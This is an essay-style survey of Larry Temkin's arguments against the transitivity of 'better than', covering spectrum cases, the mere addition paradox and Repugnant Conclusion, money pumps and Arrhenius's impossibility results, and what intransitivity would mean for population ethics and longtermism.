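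Temkin's version in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste* begins with two questions. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long. The second is whether, in a very long life, it would be better to have fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, or sixteen bites a month and no torture. The torture has no lasting effects, and a pill afterwards removes the memory of it. Temkin has put these questions to thousands of people and estimates that well over 95 per cent choose the shorter pain in the first case and the extra monthly bite in the second.

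These answers are inconsistent if "better than" is transitive. Imagine a series of lives that starts with the two years of torture, where the pain in each life is slightly milder but lasts much longer than in the one before. According to the first answer, each life is better than the next. Eventually the pain is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month, and transitivity implies that the life with the torture is better than the life with the bites. Temkin's explanation is that we multiply intensity by duration when the pains are similar, but not when one would ruin years of a person's life and the other would hardly matter.

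The first answer is convincing only if the steps are small, which makes the series very long. In one comparison, Temkin gives the torture an intensity of −597 for two years and the next pain −596 for four. Voorhoeve points out that if the duration keeps doubling in this way, the last pain lasts longer than the universe has existed. At an intensity of −1, the pain lasts about 5 × 10<sup>179</sup> years. Temkin suggests that a shorter series might be possible, since seven steps of two inches lead from a very short man to a very tall one, and seven doublings turn one year into 128. But Voorhoeve objects that Temkin doesn't support the analogy. If only seven steps separate torture from a mosquito bite, some of them must reduce the pain considerably, and it is no longer obvious that a person should refuse to suffer twice as long in exchange for that reduction.

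Voorhoeve also cites psychological research on how people compare options that differ in two ways. When two pains have nearly the same intensity, people concentrate on duration and give intensity too little weight. When they compare torture with a mosquito bite, the large difference in intensity leads them to neglect duration. These habits would produce the pattern of answers Temkin reports even if "better than" were transitive. The research is therefore a reason to doubt that all of the answers are right, though it doesn't show which one is wrong.

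Spectrum arguments can avoid very long lives by using many people instead. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin judges that it would be worse for fifty people to suffer a severe psychosis than for practically any number to catch a slight cold. We could connect the two cases by a series of illnesses, each slightly milder than the last but affecting many more people. People seem to agree less about this version. The only relevant study Voorhoeve knew of found that a minority of respondents accepted both kinds of trade-off that the argument requires.

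The numbers are also enormous. Broome (2004), in *Weighing lives*, argues that even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people and should rely on theory instead. He compares this with bridge-building, where people could judge a log by eye but needed calculations for suspension bridges, whose cables look too thin. Michael Huemer, who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, adds that our feelings don't grow in proportion to the quantities, so a billion years of pain doesn't feel anything like a thousand times as bad as a million. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, replies to both and finds the case for distrusting such intuitions unconvincing.

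This dispute matters less for the original paradox, which doesn't need large numbers. If we start with ten people at 100 and add ten more at 40, Parfit's three judgements conflict in the same way (leaving aside whether so few people could keep the species going). Even after 21 rounds of the longer argument, there would be about 21 million people, fewer than live in Australia. Doubts about huge numbers are a better objection to spectrum arguments, and to the claim that no number of lives barely worth living could be better than A.

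Another way to resist a spectrum argument is to say that two neighbouring members of the series are incommensurable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. The series then doesn't produce a cycle. "Better than" can still be transitive, since a transitive relation can leave some pairs unranked, as "at least two inches taller than" does. Handfield prefers this reply to giving up transitivity, partly because many philosophers already accept incommensurability for other reasons. But in Temkin's example, the reply requires denying, at some point in the series, that a pain is better than a slightly less intense one that lasts five times as long.

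### What Temkin now claims

For many years Temkin argued that cases like these gave us good reason to conclude that "better than" is not transitive. In *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, the 2014 article that presents some of his book's arguments, he writes that "my earlier claims were too strong, and hence misleading". He now describes his arguments as impossibility arguments, which show that several attractive premises can't all be true but leave open which to reject. In the torture case there are three:

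- Transitivity.
- The First Standard View, that a slightly more intense pain is generally better than a slightly milder one that lasts much longer.
- The Second Standard View, that a pain with a serious effect on someone's life is generally worse than a trivial one of almost any duration.

Temkin thinks giving up any of these would have deeply implausible implications. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who lets one fall, can't bear to lose it, and saves it by dropping another.

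The premises of the mere addition paradox are Parfit's three judgements and transitivity. Temkin's present position is easier to defend than his old one, because he needs to show only that rejecting transitivity is a serious option. But it gives less support to someone who hopes to keep all three judgements, because they still need a reason to give up transitivity rather than one of the judgements. Temkin expects people to disagree about that choice for years to come.

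## What giving up transitivity would do for population ethics and longtermism

### Does it block the Repugnant Conclusion?

The argument that Z is better than A depends on transitivity to link its 42 comparisons. Without transitivity, someone can accept all of them and still say that Z is worse than A. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2024) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to test whether a smaller concession would resolve the original paradox.

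In their version, A, A+ and B are descriptions that can each be true in several possible worlds, and the ranking applies to the worlds. One description is at least as good as another if, among the worlds where either is true, it is true in at least one of the best. They encoded Parfit's three judgements, taking A+ to be at least as good as A. The judgements again contradicted one another when the ranking of worlds was transitive. When transitivity was not required, a program that searches for examples found one with only three worlds in which the judgements were consistent.

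They also tried weaker conditions, each under three different rules for deciding what the best worlds require:

| Condition on the ranking of worlds | What it means | Are the judgements consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclicity | No series of strict improvements leads back to its start | Yes, under all three rules |
| Quasi-transitivity | "Better than" is transitive, but "equally good" need not be | Yes under two rules; under the third, not if the number of worlds is finite |
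| Interval order | "Equally good" can fail to be transitive, but only because small differences go unnoticed | No, under any rule |

Parent and Benzmüller conclude that we can avoid the paradox by weakening transitivity instead of discarding it. But weakening it is less helpful if A, A+ and B are each a single outcome. Quasi-transitivity then brings the contradiction back, because A is better than B and B is better than A+, which together imply that A is better than A+. Acyclicity allows the three judgements, since A and A+ can be equally good, but it rules out the version with the improved A+, where all three judgements are strict and form a cycle. Anyone who wants to keep every step of the long argument and still rank A above Z has to accept a cycle too.

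Accepting the cycle removes an argument for Z but doesn't give a reason to prefer A. The shortfall ranking, for example, compares outcomes by how far the people in them fall below the best level open to them. If the ten billion people in A also exist in Z, each of them falls short by about 99 in Z, and A is better by 991 billion. If A and Z have nobody in common, nobody in either outcome could have been better off, so both shortfalls are zero and the outcomes tie. If they share exactly one person, A is better by 99.

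A tie technically avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since Z is not better. But most people who reject that conclusion think A is better, whoever lives in Z. They need a further ideal, such as the view that no number of lives barely worth living can make up for the loss of excellent ones. Temkin accepts something like this. In *Rethinking the Good* he writes that we care about how well-being is distributed and how the distribution affects people's lives, as well as how much of it there is. Such an ideal ranks A above Z whoever lives in them, so that comparison no longer needs the person-affecting view. But the ideal must still have little or no force between neighbouring populations in the series, where quality falls only slightly.

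### Choosing from a cycle

Suppose a community in A can move to the improved A+, and later to B. The first move raises the original people from 100 to 101 and adds ten billion good lives. Once those people exist, A is no longer possible, and B is better than staying at the improved A+. The community ends at 80, in an outcome it judges worse than A, although each move was better than the only alternative at the time. It could avoid this by refusing either move, but then it would be choosing against one of its own pairwise judgements.

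In the money-pump objection, a planner who has not yet created anybody holds a plan for A. Each change of plan lowers everyone's welfare by 0.01. The planner accepts this loss to switch to the improved A+, then to B, and then back to A, and ends up with the original plan, but with everyone at 99.97 instead of 100. After a thousand rounds, everyone would be at 70.

One reply is that real populations can't cycle through the outcomes in this way, because people who exist can't be made never to have existed. But a planner who is still deciding which people will exist can cycle between plans. Another reply is that a planner who foresees the later offers is choosing among all three outcomes, so the pairwise judgements no longer apply. On the shortfall ranking, A is best when all three are available, so the planner would keep the first plan. This reply doesn't help a planner who learns of each offer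 only when it arrives.

Handfield thinks anyone defending intransitive preferences will almost certainly have to say that people should sometimes choose against their preferences. People who merely find some options incomparable are also open to money pumps, but they can defend themselves more easily. A rule such as keeping what they have whenever neither option is better protects them against many of these schemes. The money-pump objection makes it harder to see how intransitive judgements could guide anyone, but it does not prove that "better than" is transitive, since a judgement can be true even if acting on it is costly.

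The difficulty remains even when nobody is trading. On a simple consequentialist view, an act is wrong unless its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative. In a choice among A, the improved A+ and B, every act would be wrong. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, considers treating this as a genuine moral dilemma that we should try not to get into, but rejects that reading because he thinks it must always be possible to avoid acting wrongly.

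We could instead say that an act is wrong only if some other available act is right. In a cycle no act is right, so none would be wrong either. Arrhenius replies by adding an option in which everyone has a terrible life. Choosing it would obviously be wrong, but the revised view implies that it isn't, because there is still no right act.

### The paradox without "better than"

Perhaps we could drop the ranking of outcomes and ask only what we ought to choose. David Boonin hoped to solve the paradox in this form. We could then say that we may choose A+ over A, ought to choose B over A+ and A over B, and ought to choose A when all three are available. These claims are consistent because what we ought to do can depend on the alternatives.

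Arrhenius shows that a contradiction returns if we add some plausible conditions. His paradox differs slightly from Parfit's. The names and figures below are only for illustration:

| Outcome | Population |
|---|---|
| High | 10 billion people at 100 |
| Mixed | 10 billion at 101 and 10,000 billion at 1 |
| Low-2 | 10,010 billion at 2 |
| Low-3 | 10,010 billion at 3 |

Suppose that these are the only options and that nothing besides people's well-being is at stake:

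1. It is wrong to choose Low-2, because Low-3 has the same number of people, equally well off and at a higher level.
2. If it is wrong to choose Low-2, it is wrong to choose Mixed, which has the same number of people, more inequality and an average of only 1.1.
3. If it is wrong to choose Mixed, it is wrong to choose High, because Mixed has ten billion people at a higher level than anyone in High, and everyone else in it has a life worth living.
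4. If it is wrong to choose High, it is wrong to choose Low-3, because no number of lives at such a low level is a better choice than High.

Every option is therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that we can always avoid acting wrongly. The proof doesn't use the relation "better than", so denying that this relation is transitive doesn't affect it.

Arrhenius proves a similar result about value. He replaces transitivity with the weaker condition that in any set of populations, at least one is no worse than any other. This allows populations to be incomparable, and it allows cycles as long as some population outside the cycle is no worse than any other. But the corresponding judgements about High, Mixed and Low-2 violate this condition, because they make each population worse than one of the others.

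Someone who accepts the shortfall ranking would deny the third step. If the ten billion people in High exist in all four outcomes, and the other three outcomes contain the same people as each other, the total shortfall is 10 billion in High, 980 billion in Low-3, 10,990 billion in Low-2 and 20,000 billion in Mixed. High is then the best choice, even though Mixed is the worst.

Arrhenius agrees that the third step is open to question, partly because it may not be sensitive enough to the alternatives. He says a contradiction still follows if we replace it with two conditions that are much harder to deny. One is that there is some number of horrible lives that it would be wrong to add if we could instead add some number of lives worth living. The shortfall ranking fails even this condition, because people with horrible lives who would otherwise not exist have no better level open to them, so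 the ranking counts their suffering as zero. The same is true of Temkin's Narrow Person-Affecting View as he states it, which is another reason he needs other ideals.

### Other ways out

Huemer accepts that Z is better than A. Budolfson and Spears (2022) argue in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that no plausible theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion once we count all its forms, including some that philosophers have overlooked. They conclude that avoiding it should not be a test of a good theory. If they are right, rejecting transitivity would mean giving up a lot without avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. But people who find it hard to accept that Z is better than A may still find it hard after learning that other theories have similar implications.

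They also think that population ethics matters less for policy than philosophers suppose. Even if birth and death rates moved immediately to levels that would eventually keep the population steady, there would be about 9 billion people in 2050 instead of 10 billion, and they estimate that emissions would be only about 10 per cent lower. This is good evidence about climate policy over the next few decades, but we can infer little from it about choices that could affect the number of people for millennia.

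Another response is that some neighbouring populations in the series are incomparable. This leaves a puzzle about why each population seems better than the one before. Hedden's *Transitivity, Majority Rule, and the Repugnant Conclusion* discusses an answer by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. They consider a series in which each population might be ten times as large as the one before, with 95 per cent of its quality of life. These populations can be permissibly ranked in many ways. For each neighbouring pair, the later population is better on most of these rankings, but the final population is worse than the first on all of them. On their account, each population seems better than the one before because we mistake "better on most rankings" for "better".

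For this to work, value on each ranking must rise, drop sharply, and then rise again. The drop might come where people lose the best things in life, and different rankings might put it in different places. Hedden objects that some lives are barely worth living even though they include the best things, because they also include nearly as much suffering, so a series ending in such lives need not contain a drop. He also argues that if we can draw one vague line between better and worse kinds of life, we can draw many. If every way of drawing them is permissible, most rankings could place each population below the one before.

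Hedden suggests that the populations get better for a while and then get worse, and that it is vague where the peak lies. This fits his series naturally, because size and quality change together, but it is harder to apply to the mere addition series, where each round has an adding step and a levelling step. If a round past the peak makes things worse, at least one of these steps must fail to be an improvement, so we again have to question the judgements that made the paradox difficult.

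*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto 2024) shows how a transitive ranking can avoid the repugnant conclusion by accepting that mere addition can make an outcome worse. The ranking sums a measure of total well-being that can never exceed a fixed limit and a kind of average found by multiplying people's levels together. No number of tiny lives can then outweigh a population at a high enough level. But adding people can lower the average, which falls from 100 in A to about 63 in A+ and would fall to zero if a single person at zero were added.

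### Longtermism

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in many present decisions. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue for it on the grounds that an astronomical number of people could live in the future and that what happens matters equally whenever it happens. If adding good lives makes the world better in proportion to their number, as the total view implies, the stakes are enormous.

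The mere addition paradox indirectly supports the total view, because people who reject that view to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion seem to face the conclusion anyway. If transitivity fails, they no longer face it, and their objection to the total view regains its force. The total view could still be true, and longtermism may not depend on it. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson lists many critics who have suggested that rejecting the total view, or expected value theory, is enough to refute longtermism. But Greaves and MacAskill have a version of their argument that doesn't depend on adding people. They suppose that the future population will be large and roughly fixed in size, and look for ways to raise its average well-being, as Southan (2022) explains in a summary of a paper by Mogensen.

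Steele (2022) argues that even neutrality about creating good lives does not easily avoid longtermist conclusions. On some versions of neutrality, enough additional good lives in the future can offset a severe loss to people alive today, even if those lives don't make the outcome better overall. She thinks critics would do better to challenge longtermists' empirical assumptions.

Intransitivity is a more serious problem for how longtermists usually compare options. To calculate an expected value, we give each outcome a number, multiply it by the outcome's probability and add up the results. No numbers can represent a cycle, since the number for A would have to be higher than itself. Temkin points out in *Rethinking the Good* that transitivity is a key premise of expected utility theory, so much of decision theory and economics would need revision without it. Fixing the population size doesn't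 guarantee transitivity, since his outcomes IV, V and VI all contain 20 billion people.

We could still assign numbers within a single choice, as the shortfall ranking does, but adding one more possible future could reverse the order of two others. This matters more for some longtermist claims than for others. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case concerns a small set of risks in a small set of choices. Someone who only wants to prevent extinction may need just a few comparisons, which may not form a cycle, while ranking every use of money by its expected effect on the far future requires a great many, often between populations of very different sizes.

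Little has been written directly about what Temkin's arguments mean for longtermism. The fullest discussion is the essay *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* (2025), in which Yeoh gives a 20 per cent chance that Temkin's strong claim about intransitivity is correct. Yeoh reports that the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) cites Temkin but doesn't discuss his arguments in depth, and that Steele's chapter there mentions the possibility of relaxing transitivity but keeps it while examining neutrality.

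Yeoh imagines a choice between saving 10 million lives for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe in which trillions of future lives would be lost. The second option saves more lives on average only if more than 10 trillion are at stake. He argues that choosing the first could be rational, partly because "better than" may be intransitive here. But an intransitive cycle needs at least three options, and he doesn't identify a third. Even if he did, a cycle would count against the first option as much as the second. His appeal to fairness and present obligations gives a better reason to save the 10 million, and it doesn't depend on intransitivity.

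People can also care about the long future without adding up well-being. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), Parfit imagines that everyone could live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children, so that human history would end with them. He thought it would probably be "very much worse" if there were no future people, given what they could achieve over the next million or billion years. The Narrow Person-Affecting View implies the opposite, because the people alive now would gain and nobody else would exist to be harmed. Parfit held his view while still rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion.

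Temkin shares Parfit's concern. In *Rethinking the Good* he imagines four civilisations in different galaxies, each lasting a thousand years. He isn't troubled by the empty space beyond them if all four exist at the same time, but it troubles him a great deal if they follow one another and the universe is then empty for ever. He thinks our civilisation should make significant sacrifices to keep the universe habitable after those 4,000 years, even if we were certain to die out after the first thousand.

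Each version contains four civilisations lasting a thousand years, so total well-being can't explain the difference in his reaction. He thinks it very important that many periods of time contain flourishing beings, and much less important that many regions of space do so. He admits that this view may be indefensible, but it gives a recognisable reason to care about extinction without requiring the total view or a complete ranking of possible futures. It gives a weaker reason to want the future population to be as large as possible, since a modest number of people living well in each period might be enough.
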